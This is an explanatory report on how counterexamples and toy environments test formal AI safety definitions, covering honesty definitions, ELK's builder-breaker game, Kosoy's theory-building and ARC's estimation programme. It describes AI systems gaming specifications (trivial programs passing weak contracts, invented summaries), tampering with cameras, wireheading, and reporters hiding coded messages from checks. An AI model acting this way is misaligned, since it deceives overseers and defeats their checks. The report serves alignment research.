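# Counterexamples and toy environments as tests of formal safety definitions

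## What a formal safety definition is and what counts against one

A formal safety definition is a mathematical statement that should be true of exactly those AI systems that have some desired property, such as honesty or willingness to accept shutdown. The informal property is called the desideratum. Researchers need a formal definition to prove that a system is safe, because a proof must have a precise conclusion, and "this system is honest" isn't precise until someone specifies what honesty requires. The definition may not match the desideratum, in which case a system can be proven to satisfy a definition of honesty and still mislead its users.

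Proofs are appealing because testing has limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper argues that developers of high-risk systems should supply a guarantee built from a world model, which describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification. Such a guarantee holds only relative to the model and the specification. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, similarly writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that a proof reduces the problem of trusting an AI design to the problem of trusting the model's assumptions. Those assumptions can be false, as when someone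 using a provably secure login protocol chooses their birthday as the password.

### Three kinds of error

The proof itself may be false. Computer checking makes this rare, but checkers are programs and have bugs. In July 2026 the developers of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, disclosed in Lean's release notes (2026) that a malicious program could make the core of the checker accept any theorem, including a contradiction. The developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, traces the discovery to an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. They pushed a fix an hour after the report. Soon afterwards, the security company Trail of Bits found another case. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked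 as checked. The core of the checker was sound this time, but a function for splitting text gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction.

A valid proof can also rest on a false assumption about the world. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three server programs that came with machine-checked proofs. It reported 16 bugs, 11 of them around the thin layer of code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. One server was written on the assumption that a single read from the network would always return a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part arrived. Three more bugs were in the verification tools. More than eight months of searching found no bugs in the proven protocols. A proof about an AI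 system that deals with people needs far more assumptions than a proof about a server, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate.

The last two of the 16 bugs were in the specifications. People who use a replicated server (one that runs as several copies, in case some fail) generally expect it to carry out each request once, even if the network delivers the request twice. One of the three systems, IronFleet, did this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the modified server still passed verification because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission, and that the guarantee they had in mind didn't cover the feature. It is therefore arguable whether this was a bug, and no proof could settle the question,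 because the answer depends on what people wanted from the server. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that, for software in general, only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

Mathematicians run into the same error. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) set an AI system to work on problems by Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Of the 200 answers they could grade as right or wrong, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 answered the problem Erdős had in mind. In one case the flaw was in Erdős's own wording, which the database had copied faithfully from one of his papers. They note that formal verification does not help with this. Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models on open conjectures, therefore checks proofs and problem statements separately. Software checks the proofs, and where a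 conjecture had no formal statement and Epoch AI had to produce one, a mathematician confirmed that it matched the original problem.

Better proof checkers address false proofs, and better science and engineering address false assumptions. A definition that doesn't capture the property it was meant to capture needs a different kind of scrutiny. The rest of this report is about only that kind of error.

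### A definition of honesty, and two cases against it

The standard evidence that a definition misses its target is a counterexample: a case that the definition and considered judgment classify differently. Take a definition that looks reasonable at first sight, that an agent is honest if every sentence it asserts is true. In symbols,

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{asserts}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S)).$$

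Suppose an AI agent sells used cars. A customer asks about a car's brakes, and the agent truthfully replies that the car passed its inspection in March. But the brakes failed in April, and the agent has the repair record on file. The definition classes the agent as honest because every sentence it asserted was true, though hardly anyone would call it honest. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes in ordinary prose how the company wants its model Claude to behave, explicitly rules out creating false impressions through "technically true statements". The definition is too permissive because it admits an agent that lacks the desideratum.

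The next customer asks about the mileage. The agent reads the odometer and tells the customer 40,000 miles, with no way of knowing that a previous owner wound the odometer back. The statement is false, so the definition classes the agent as dishonest. This is too strict, because the agent made an innocent mistake. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes, as most people would, between dishonesty, which is asserting what one disbelieves, and incompetence, which is failing to form accurate beliefs.

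One short definition thus fails in both directions at once, and this limits the possible repairs. Making it more demanding across the board would do nothing for the seller with the odometer, and relaxing it across the board would let more misleading sellers through. It has to change shape. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet when they make statements, uses the formula above to define "truthful" instead, and defines "honest" by putting belief in the place of truth:

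$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{asserts}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)).$$

This deals with the odometer but still allows the inspection reply, since the agent believes that the car passed in March. *Truthful AI* also points out that a system can meet the condition by coming to believe the falsehood it would benefit from asserting. Training that rewarded both honesty and convenient falsehoods could produce such a system by accident, and an unscrupulous developer could produce one on purpose. The definition also now depends on the word "believes", which is hard to define for a machine. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect falsehoods told by language models, covers only statements that a model believes to be false and deliberately excludes misleading truths. Even so, it needs stand-ins for belief. One is that the model predicts some body of training text well when it could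 do so only by taking the statement as true. Ruling out misleading truths requires a definition of deception, which is harder to write.

An agent that never asserts anything satisfies both formulas vacuously, so passing doesn't show what it would do if it spoke. It isn't quite a counterexample, since few people would call a silent agent dishonest. *Truthful AI* recommends adding another requirement so that a system can't meet the standard by staying silent.

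Program specifications can fail in the same two ways. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) notes that a verifier may certify an incorrect program if the specification is too weak, and that a correct program may fail if it is too strong. Lahiri gives an example of a specification that is too weak, which an AI model wrote and expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The program was supposed to find the elements that two lists have in common, but the specification required only that every element of the result appear in both lists, with no repeats, so an empty result always satisfies it.

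A safety definition that is too permissive can certify a dangerous system as safe and allow it into use. One that is too strict rules out good systems, which some researchers accept deliberately. Dalrymple and colleagues describe "conservative" conditions that aim to be sufficient for safety without being necessary, for example that an AI has no incentive to influence anything in the outside world. The fact that such a condition rejects some harmless systems becomes a serious objection only when it rejects nearly everything worth building.

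### Agents, rewards and search

An agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. Kosoy's informal account of an intelligent agent adds that it builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to make and carry out plans towards particular goals. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: given what it has observed so far, the policy fixes its next action, or the odds of each possible action. A reward is a number that the agent receives as it acts, and training by reward (reinforcement learning) shifts the agent towards policies that collect more of it. A utility function gives a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. It can depend on facts that the agent never observes, such as how many people have malaria. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, with each outcome weighted by its probability under the agent's policy $\pi$:

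$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\,U(o).$$

An optimizer is any process that searches through candidates for the one that scores highest by a stated criterion. Training is an optimizer that searches through policies, and a planning agent is one that searches through its own possible actions.

A toy environment is a small formal world built so that a researcher can compute or observe everything the agent does. We can turn the car lot into one by inventing a few numbers. We give a sale utility 1 and no sale utility 0, so the expected utility of each reply is the chance that the customer buys.

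| Reply to the question about the brakes | Chance of a sale | Is every asserted sentence true? |
|---|---|---|
| "They failed in April." | 0.1 | Yes |
| No answer | 0.3 | Yes, vacuously |
| "The car passed its inspection in March." | 0.6 | Yes |
| "They are fine." | 0.7 | No |

An agent that maximizes expected utility tells the lie. If the dealer allows only replies that satisfy the original definition of honesty, the agent can't tell the lie, so it chooses the best remaining reply, the misleading one about the inspection. It therefore misleads every customer, while an agent that picked at random among the three permitted replies would mislead one in three. The maximizer only needs a reason to prefer sales and the ability to compare replies, so it can mislead customers without any wish to deceive them.

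The exact wording of a definition matters more when the system that has to satisfy it is searching for high scores. A careless definition may do little harm when the systems it covers have no particular reason to end up in the cases it misses. Dalrymple and colleagues connect the problem to Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate to stay reliable for an AI with strong planning abilities.

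Something similar to the car lot example has already happened in training. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose programs include formal contracts that a verifier checks. The verifier's verdict was the reward. The average score on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to 0.581, but the programs Tan read suggested that the model had learned less than this increase implied. For example, the contract for a puzzle about packing cowbells required only that the answer not be negative. The model's program returned zero, and the verifier correctly accepted it because the contract was too permissive.

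Tan inspected the logged answers to only five problems, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from tricks like this. A second run, on tasks screened for faithful contracts, peaked much lower, at 0.247, but some of that drop must be because the screening also removed the easiest tasks.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, looked for the same tendency after training. They count a model as gaming its specification when it does something that its developers or users didn't intend and that scores highly on the evaluation being used. In one of their eight settings, a model has to summarize a set of articles, but one file is empty, and the model has information that the grader checks little more than the format. Some models invent a summary for the empty file. The team also compared four pairs of models from before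 and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its specification more often, by between 32% and 170%. Part of the rise may be due to competence, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to game it. If so, a gap in a safety definition that current models can't exploit may be exploitable by more capable ones.

### Four views of what makes a definition trustworthy

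Some researchers look for failures on paper before anyone builds anything, and drop a proposal as soon as somebody describes one plausible case in which it goes wrong. Kosoy gives more weight to the theory around a definition, and counts it as evidence for the starting assumptions when they lead to a rich, explanatory theory that fits with other fields. Others work out what an agent that satisfies the definition would do in a toy environment or a decision problem. Software engineers such as Lahiri test the specification itself against worked examples, deliberately wrong answers and the judgment of the person who asked for the program.

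They disagree about whether a counterexample calls for repairing a definition or giving it up, and whether a small environment can contain the failures that matter. They also disagree about how accurate a definition has to be before a strong optimizer stops finding gaps in it, and how strongly it supports a definition that capable people have looked for a counterexample and found none.

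## Searching for a failure before anything is built

Paul Christiano's *My research methodology* (2021) describes in detail how to look for failures on paper. It applies a worst-case standard, under which any plausible failure counts against a proposal, even a very unlikely one. Christiano wants to avoid AI systems that strategically deceive people and resist correction, which he calls egregious misalignment. Whether most techniques for avoiding it work depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as what neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. He looks for training methods that would work whatever those facts turn out to be. A method must also be competitive, meaning that it costs little more than ordinary training and produces a system about as useful.

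Most of these proposals are training methods, but each contains something close to a formal definition. Training scores candidate systems by some criterion, and a designer who relies on it assumes that the best-scoring system has the desired property. If a dishonest system can score as well as an honest one, the criterion is too permissive.

### Christiano's loop

The work alternates between thinking of a training method and thinking of a story in which it fails. One simple method has an AI learn to predict what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan whose video they would rate best. In Christiano's failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that takes control of the cameras through steps nobody can follow and makes them show a fiction that looks better than any real future.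 Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain. He still rejects the method because the story is plausible, meaning that it contradicts nothing he knows about the world.

He then adds details to see whether the story holds together. He did this with imitative generalization, a method that searches for a description of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data. In the failure story, the AI models the world atom by atom and predicts the recorded data by reading it off the simulated atoms of the computer that stores it. Any account of how atoms relate to people or cameras would make the description longer without improving its predictions, so the search leaves it out.

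This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes itself. Christiano dropped it, but the same difficulty arose in a milder version where the AI's concepts are lower-level than ours or alien to us, so the method stayed on the rejected list.

If he can't think of a failure story, he makes the method more precise, which gives a critic more to attack. If he still can't find one, the method is ready for someone to build and test. If every method seems bound to fail and he has no new ideas, he goes back over the stories in more detail. He may then add an explicit assumption about the world, such as the "strategy stealing" assumption (roughly, that an AI can keep people safe while it gathers influence on their behalf), and discard the stories that violate it. He may also try to generalize the stories into an explanation of why the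 problem can't be solved, which he would count as a kind of success.

Christiano put the chance of finding a method that survives at 25–50%. At best, he expects such a method to have convincing arguments behind it and some years of unsuccessful attempts to find a plausible failure. This wouldn't prove it safe, and experiments could still reveal a problem that everyone had missed.

The standard for "plausible" is loose, which Christiano compares to the early days of modern cryptography. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked in the comments how he could tell when a story was compelling enough to abandon a method. His example was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge work that is too complicated for them. People had pointed out early on that it might struggle with tasks like translation if each helper knew only one of the languages, yet Christiano had kept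 working on it. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He added that he could probably always have told a failure story about amplification, and that there is no clean line between a big change to a method and a new method. A researcher can therefore use the worst-case standard to find that a proposal is inadequate as it stands, but must still judge whether to repair it or give it up.

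### The guarded diamond

The main worked example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organization that Christiano founded. The paper describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the cameras will show next. The AI then chooses the actions whose predicted video people would rate best. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a convincing fake or feed the cameras a false picture, and the video would look fine.

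To predict the false picture correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. Information that the predictor uses but the video doesn't show is called its latent knowledge. To extract this knowledge, Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People must supply the training answers, which they can do reliably only in situations they understand.

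The report works with a simplified case in which the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human has one for where the diamond is. Let $z$ be everything the predictor has worked out and $v(z)$ the video it predicts. Let $T$ be the correct translation from the predictor's variables into the human's, and $H$ the conclusions a person would draw from watching the video. Two possible reporters are

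$$R_{\text{translator}}(z) = T(z), \qquad R_{\text{simulator}}(z) = H(v(z)).$$

The direct translator reports what the predictor has computed, while the human simulator reports what a person would believe. Wherever people judge the situation correctly, $T(z) = H(v(z))$, so both reporters get a perfect score in training. They differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, which is when an honest reporter is needed. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

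The report calls its method a game between a builder and a breaker. In each round, the builder proposes a training method and the breaker describes a world in which it might fail. The builder says which reporter the method ought to produce there, and the breaker describes a bad one it could produce instead. The builder can demand more detail and look for contradictions. To win, the breaker needs a clear case in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong.

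Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of "knows", and they don't expect a formal definition of the whole problem until somebody solves it. Until then, people judge each case. They argue that this does little harm for now because the failures are blatant. For example, a predictor that predicts the video correctly because it has represented a fake diamond knows, in any ordinary sense, that the real one is gone. A counterexample can therefore show that a training criterion fails before anyone has formally defined the goal.

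The builder first trains the reporter on easy questions, hoping it will stay honest on hard ones. This fails if the reporter learns to be a human simulator, which gives the answers a human would give and so also gets the easy questions right.

Next, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then supply the correct answers. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer is now penalized for missing the attack. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as a person would, but more thoroughly, and checks all hundred. It does perfectly in training but misses an attack based on physics that no person understands. The builder can extend what people understand by giving them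 AI assistants. The breaker answers that ordinary training may still discover things more efficiently than any process people can follow, so a method that competes with ordinary training would leave some of what the AI learns beyond people's understanding.

Better data didn't solve the problem, so the builder starts to score how the reporter works as well as what it answers. A penalty on complexity might favour an honest translator, which only needs to locate human concepts in the predictor, over a simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The breaker responds by making the predictor bigger. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on the human's model. The translator may have to grow as the predictor moves from representing solid objects to representing molecules, atoms and fields, until the simulator is simpler.

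The builder can instead penalize a reporter for waiting until late in the predictor's computation. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the diamond is gone, but the simulator needs the finished video. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first rigs the camera so well that nobody will notice, then steals the diamond only if the theft will go undetected. Once the predictor has worked out that the rigging succeeds, it is clear what people will believe, though not yet whether the diamond will be stolen. A reporter that answers "still there" at this point finishes sooner than an honest one.

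Some of these counterexamples are stronger than others. The breaker's counterexample to a penalty on computing time assumes that the training questions never require hard reasoning from the simulator, and the report leaves open that a clever choice of questions could give the translator a lasting advantage. All the cases also assume Bayes nets, although any real network will reason more messily. Christiano and colleagues reply that the assumption is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and that it would be odd for a method to work on a messy predictor and fail on a tidy one. That is a good reason to keep Bayes nets as a hard case, but it gives little idea of how often real training would produce a human simulator.

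Friedl et al. (2026) have since stated the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which show what causes what. Their statement might not capture the original problem, so it needs the same scrutiny as any other formal definition.

### The 2022 contest

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). A proposal won if it handled every counterexample that ARC had already described, so that defeating it would require a new assumption about the world. The announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, listed nine features of a world in which the problem seems especially hard. For example, the human's model is far simpler than the predictor's, and there may be no later action that would reveal the tampering. Entrants could also argue that some of the nine features were impossible or contradicted each other.

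The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported 30 proposals from 25 people, with $70,000 going to eight of them. Its *ELK prize results* reported a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 the rules offered for an especially promising idea. Most entries explored approaches ARC had already considered.

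One group of entries tried to detect the human simulator by checking whether its internal workings could help another model predict human behaviour. The breaker responded with a simulator whose code was scrambled too thoroughly to reuse. Another proposal relied on continuity. Suppose a robber takes one second to put a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, then a quarter, until the screen goes up between two frames. The translator's answers barely change from one attempt to the next, but the simulator's flip once the screen goes up too fast to see. A penalty on sudden changes would then favour the translator, unless the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents.

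The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI with some task. A dishonest reporter can pass this test by hiding a code in its choice of words. ARC thought this trick was almost always available and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that the trick defeated. Other proposals blocked it, so the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in plausible claims about things nobody can check, such as events on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded those proposals prizes. The contest therefore gave a rough measure of how much the breaker had to assume, which a simple pass or fail would not have provided. ARC admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls".

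Many of the counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. The breaker can then usually add whatever a new test requires and still have a reporter that is simpler and faster than the translator. Because the counterexamples share this assumption, they are not independent evidence that the problem is hard. If honest translation turned out to be simple and fast in practice, many of them would fail.

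### Does the game throw away good ideas?

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) keeps the game but relaxes the worst-case standard. Demski treats the game as cooperative, with both players mapping the possible proposals and each responsible for avoiding a different kind of mistake.

In Demski's account, a breaker describes a failure that a plan hasn't ruled out, without predicting that it will happen. For example, an AI trained by reward might "wirehead", that is, seize control of the reward signal. Rewards alone can't rule this out, because an AI that cares only about the signal would have earned the same rewards in training. Someone might conclude from the safety literature that researchers expect wireheading, but a plan that depended on it would be about as bad, and the breaker would then ask what happens if the AI doesn't wirehead.

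Demski also lets the builder argue for a probabilistic conclusion. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of this is about one in a thousand, which may be too high if the outcome is a catastrophe. With billions of coins, the chance is negligible. The players should also ask whether one unlikely counterexample suggests that there are many others like it, since together they may be too likely to dismiss.

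Early objections should be broad and informal, and rule out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only minor technical faults, the proposal is doing well and needs a more formal statement. Demski thinks researchers should try to define the words that keep coming up in these arguments, such as "agent", "optimization" and "beliefs", so the game also helps them decide which formal definitions they need.

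Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the routine pushes people into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In Turner's example, a network that has learned to predict and imitate data is then rewarded for approaching a diamond but not other objects. Turner conjectured that such a network wouldn't yet model its own training in detail, so early rewards would attach to its concept of a diamond, and it might never develop an interest in the reward itself. Turner accepted that this could be wrong. But a breaker tends to conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, when the useful question is which training conditions would make it work. Experiments could help answer that, for instance by finding the concepts behind an imitation-trained network's decisions and tracking which of them the rewards strengthen.

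Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument or to test the assumption. If players treat every counterexample as decisive and never return to discarded proposals, the problem is how they play. Turner largely accepted this and said the criticism was aimed at the game as people usually practise it. Demski admitted to a bias against experiments, because it is hard to see how results from today's systems carry over to much more capable ones.

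Demski and Turner still disagreed about the diamond. Demski expected that a large enough network would already contain a part that models the training process before any reward training. Turner expected early training to build on simple features, comparable to the edge detectors in a vision system, long before the network modelled its training. Demski would consider the problem of hidden deceptive goals basically solved if someone found a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process, but knew of nobody who had.

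Demski's defence works for the relaxed game, in which a measurement can show that a counterexample is too improbable to matter. It doesn't work for Christiano's stricter version in the latent-knowledge report, where a method must not fail in the test case "regardless of how likely that is". An experiment showing that networks nearly always learn the direct translator would be excellent news, but that rule would still exclude a method that failed in the rare exceptions. Turner's objection therefore applies more strongly to the stricter version. Christiano does, however, recommend pursuing theory and experiments in parallel, and thinks there may be an even chance that no big theoretical insight is coming.

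### ARC's current programme

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now spends much of its effort on a narrower mathematical problem. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by ARC's Michael Winer, describes the plan to monitor a network's training, record the structure the network acquires, and use that record to estimate how often it would do something catastrophic. Researchers would then train the network to lower the estimate.

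The alternative of running the network on random inputs and counting the catastrophes fails when they are rare. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Estimating its probability by sampling would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

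ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling. In the first wording, every network $M$ with weights $\theta$ has a short explanation $\pi$ from which an estimator $G$ can calculate the network's average output, with

$$\big(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

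The right-hand side is the squared error expected from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples, and $G$ may take only about as long as running those samples. $G$ must also be "mechanistic", which roughly means it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has $2^n$ possible inputs and outputs 1 on all hundred that were tested, and the only available explanation suggests an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$.

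The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a counterexample to its own wording. The explanation could contain the average and $G$ could copy it out, so the accuracy condition was vacuous. In the repaired version, the network takes a second, randomly chosen input $c$, and $G$ has to be accurate on average over all values of $c$, because a short explanation cannot store a separate answer for each one. This is the builder–breaker exchange in the formal stage that Demski describes, although ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

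Other parts of the programme rely on proofs and measurements. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies simple, untrained neural networks with random weights. ARC's algorithm tracks how a whole distribution of inputs changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any particular input. ARC proved that it beats sampling when the layers are wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best algorithms sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. ARC's 2022 contest was for proposals that ARC couldn't easily break, but in its 2026 contest, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC asks entrants to improve these algorithms.

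The problem remains unsolved for trained networks, and counterexamples still guide the work on it. One idea is to find a structured distribution from which a trained network's weights look like a random draw. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by applying a one-way function (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) to its own weights, and the structure that matters would then be in the function's output. A problem like the scrambled simulator from the 2022 contest also arises here. Most cryptographers believe a program can be disguised so well that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, inspecting the finished network would not reveal it, which is why Winer wants to watch the structure form during training.

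It would be hard to refute the matching sampling principle with a single bad result. When an estimator does worse than sampling, ARC can say that the explanation was incomplete, so a refutation would have to show that no short explanation of that network is good enough. But ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of identifying structure and turning it into advice for an estimator, and Winer writes that continued failure to find one "will be a huge red flag".

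## Trusting a definition because of the theory it supports

Kosoy cares more about what researchers can build on a definition than about testing it one case at a time, as a breaker does. In Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023), she says she wants a rigorous definition of an aligned agent, and then algorithms that provably meet it. Where proofs are out of reach, she would accept conjectures with strong support, as cryptographers do. She doesn't think experiments are enough by themselves, because a trend measured in today's systems may stop holding at some threshold or when developers switch to different algorithms, and without a theory nobody would predict the change.

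*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* recommends that researchers start with plausible assumptions and try to build a theory. It counts richness, connections with other fields, explanatory power and practical usefulness each as evidence that the theory is on the right track. Researchers who can't build such a theory have probably learned something too.

### Expected utility

Her main example is expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries, and made a few assumptions about its preferences. For example, the agent can rank any two lotteries, its rankings never go in a circle, and mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change which it prefers. They proved that such an agent acts as if it had a utility function $U$ and preferred whichever lottery has the higher expected utility:

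$$A \succsim B \iff \mathbb{E}[U(A)] \ge \mathbb{E}[U(B)].$$

Such results are known as coherence theorems, and their critics often attack one of the assumptions. The economist Maurice Allais offered people a choice between \$1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of \$1 million, a 10% chance of \$5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. But given a choice between an 11% chance of \$1 million and a 10% chance of \$5 million, many of them prefer the chance of \$5 million. No utility function allows both choices, because with amounts in millions, the first requires $0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) + 0.01\,U(0)$ and the second requires the reverse inequality.

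Kosoy thinks objections to single assumptions miss the point of the theorem, which shows that a few natural assumptions lead to one narrow mathematical object. She takes this as evidence that the object is a useful model, not as conclusive proof that expected utility is philosophically correct, and she doubts such a proof could exist. She gives more weight to the theories that expected utility supports, such as control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She also thinks people tend to change irrational behaviour once they learn about it, so it probably reflects limited computation or noise, not what they really want. This explanation is less convincing for people who have seen the algebra and still want to make both of Allais's choices.

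In her view, a productive objection would offer a demonstrably better alternative, or show that some very concrete problem can't be solved without one. Her own theory of infra-Bayesianism began with a concrete problem. It is for agents in a world too complicated for them to model fully. Instead of one probability distribution, the agent has a set $\mathcal{C}$ of them, and it chooses the policy that does best in the worst case:

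$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[U \mid \pi].$$

Kosoy points out that this is still expected utility if we imagine a game against an opponent, nicknamed Murphy, who picks the worst distribution. She takes this as a sign that the older theory remains useful. It also shows how much the older theory can accommodate. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that rewards exactly that behaviour, so "it maximizes expected utility" is vacuous as a definition of an agent, despite the rich theory around it. Kosoy's proposed measure of agency addresses this by penalizing complicated utility functions.

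### Letting the theory settle hard cases

Kosoy treats people as agents with utility functions. Critics object that people are inconsistent, or that each person is really several competing agents. She replies that the Sun's centre of mass isn't well defined either, because nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the Sun, yet astronomers use the concept without trouble. She would start with the simplest model and complicate it only when researchers understand it well and can see that it's inadequate. She doesn't expect philosophical argument alone to settle the matter. She thinks researchers should develop the theory, compare it with intuition and cognitive science, and see what it implies about the disputed cases. She also thinks that a correct theory will eventually become a source of intuitions itself.

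On this view, when a definition and considered judgment disagree, the judgment may have to change. This happens in science, as when people learned more biology and stopped counting whales as fish. But a theory becomes harder to refute if we can use it to revise the judgments we test it against. Changing our minds about whether someone with shifting preferences is one agent or several seems fairly harmless, but it would be much riskier to conclude from a theory that a system which misleads its users is honest.

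### The argument from unexpected reach

A definition made for one problem sometimes solves others as well. This suggests that it captures something real, since a definition contrived to fit one problem would be unlikely to help with the others.

Supporters of infra-Bayesian physicalism, the theory behind Kosoy's PreDCA proposal, make this argument. Kosoy developed the theory to address a problem with agents that look for the simplest description of their own observations. The laws of physics are simple in terms of particles and fields but very complicated in terms of the pixels in an agent's camera, so such an agent can form bizarre beliefs about its own importance. The theory instead describes a universe by the computations it runs. Its supporters say this also lets an agent care about things it never observes, gives different agents' goals a common form, and explains how an agent can reason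 about itself as part of the world.

These successes aren't all independent. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats unobserved values and the comparison of goals as parts of one problem, and the theory solves both with one change. It makes values depend on computations, which are the same for every agent, rather than on each agent's private observations. The theory's supporters also chose which problems to list. Kosoy found her key problems by asking what was missing from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Someone who started elsewhere might have picked problems on which the theory does worse.

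Newcomb's problem is a good test of whether a theory's reach was unexpected. A player can take only a closed box, or both it and a second box that holds \$1,000. A reliable predictor has put \$1 million in the closed box only if it expects the player to leave the \$1,000 behind. Taking both boxes seems to guarantee an extra \$1,000, yet players who take only the closed box leave much richer. Because the predictor simulates the player, a player who tried to simulate the predictor would have to simulate itself, and infra-Bayesianism is meant for worlds that an agent can't simulate. Kosoy showed that infra-Bayesian agents behave optimally in problems like this. However, she told Petillo that she arrived at the theory by thinking about uncertainty over the results of computations, a subject people had taken up because of puzzles like Newcomb's. The more general motivation came later. Since Newcomb's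 problem was part of what led to the theory, this success is weaker evidence than a success on a problem nobody had in mind.

There is also a selection effect. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) defends studying agents through mathematics, without experiments, by comparing it to the theory of computation, much of which predates modern computers. A commenter objected that people remember the elegant mathematics that proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't, and that computation may be unusually easy to formalize. Another commenter replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and listed ideas that began with pure thought, including Einstein's on simultaneity and Galileo's on relative motion. The first commenter answered that those ideas lasted because scientists went on to test them. A definition's reach is therefore a good reason to investigate it, but the definition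 still needs testing.

### How a proof can cover every attack

A builder who blocks one attack may face endless others. Cryptography suggests an approach that doesn't require listing the attacks. *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (Goldreich, 2006) argues that a designer can justify assumptions about an adversary's computing power but not about its strategy, because attackers look for whatever the designer didn't expect.

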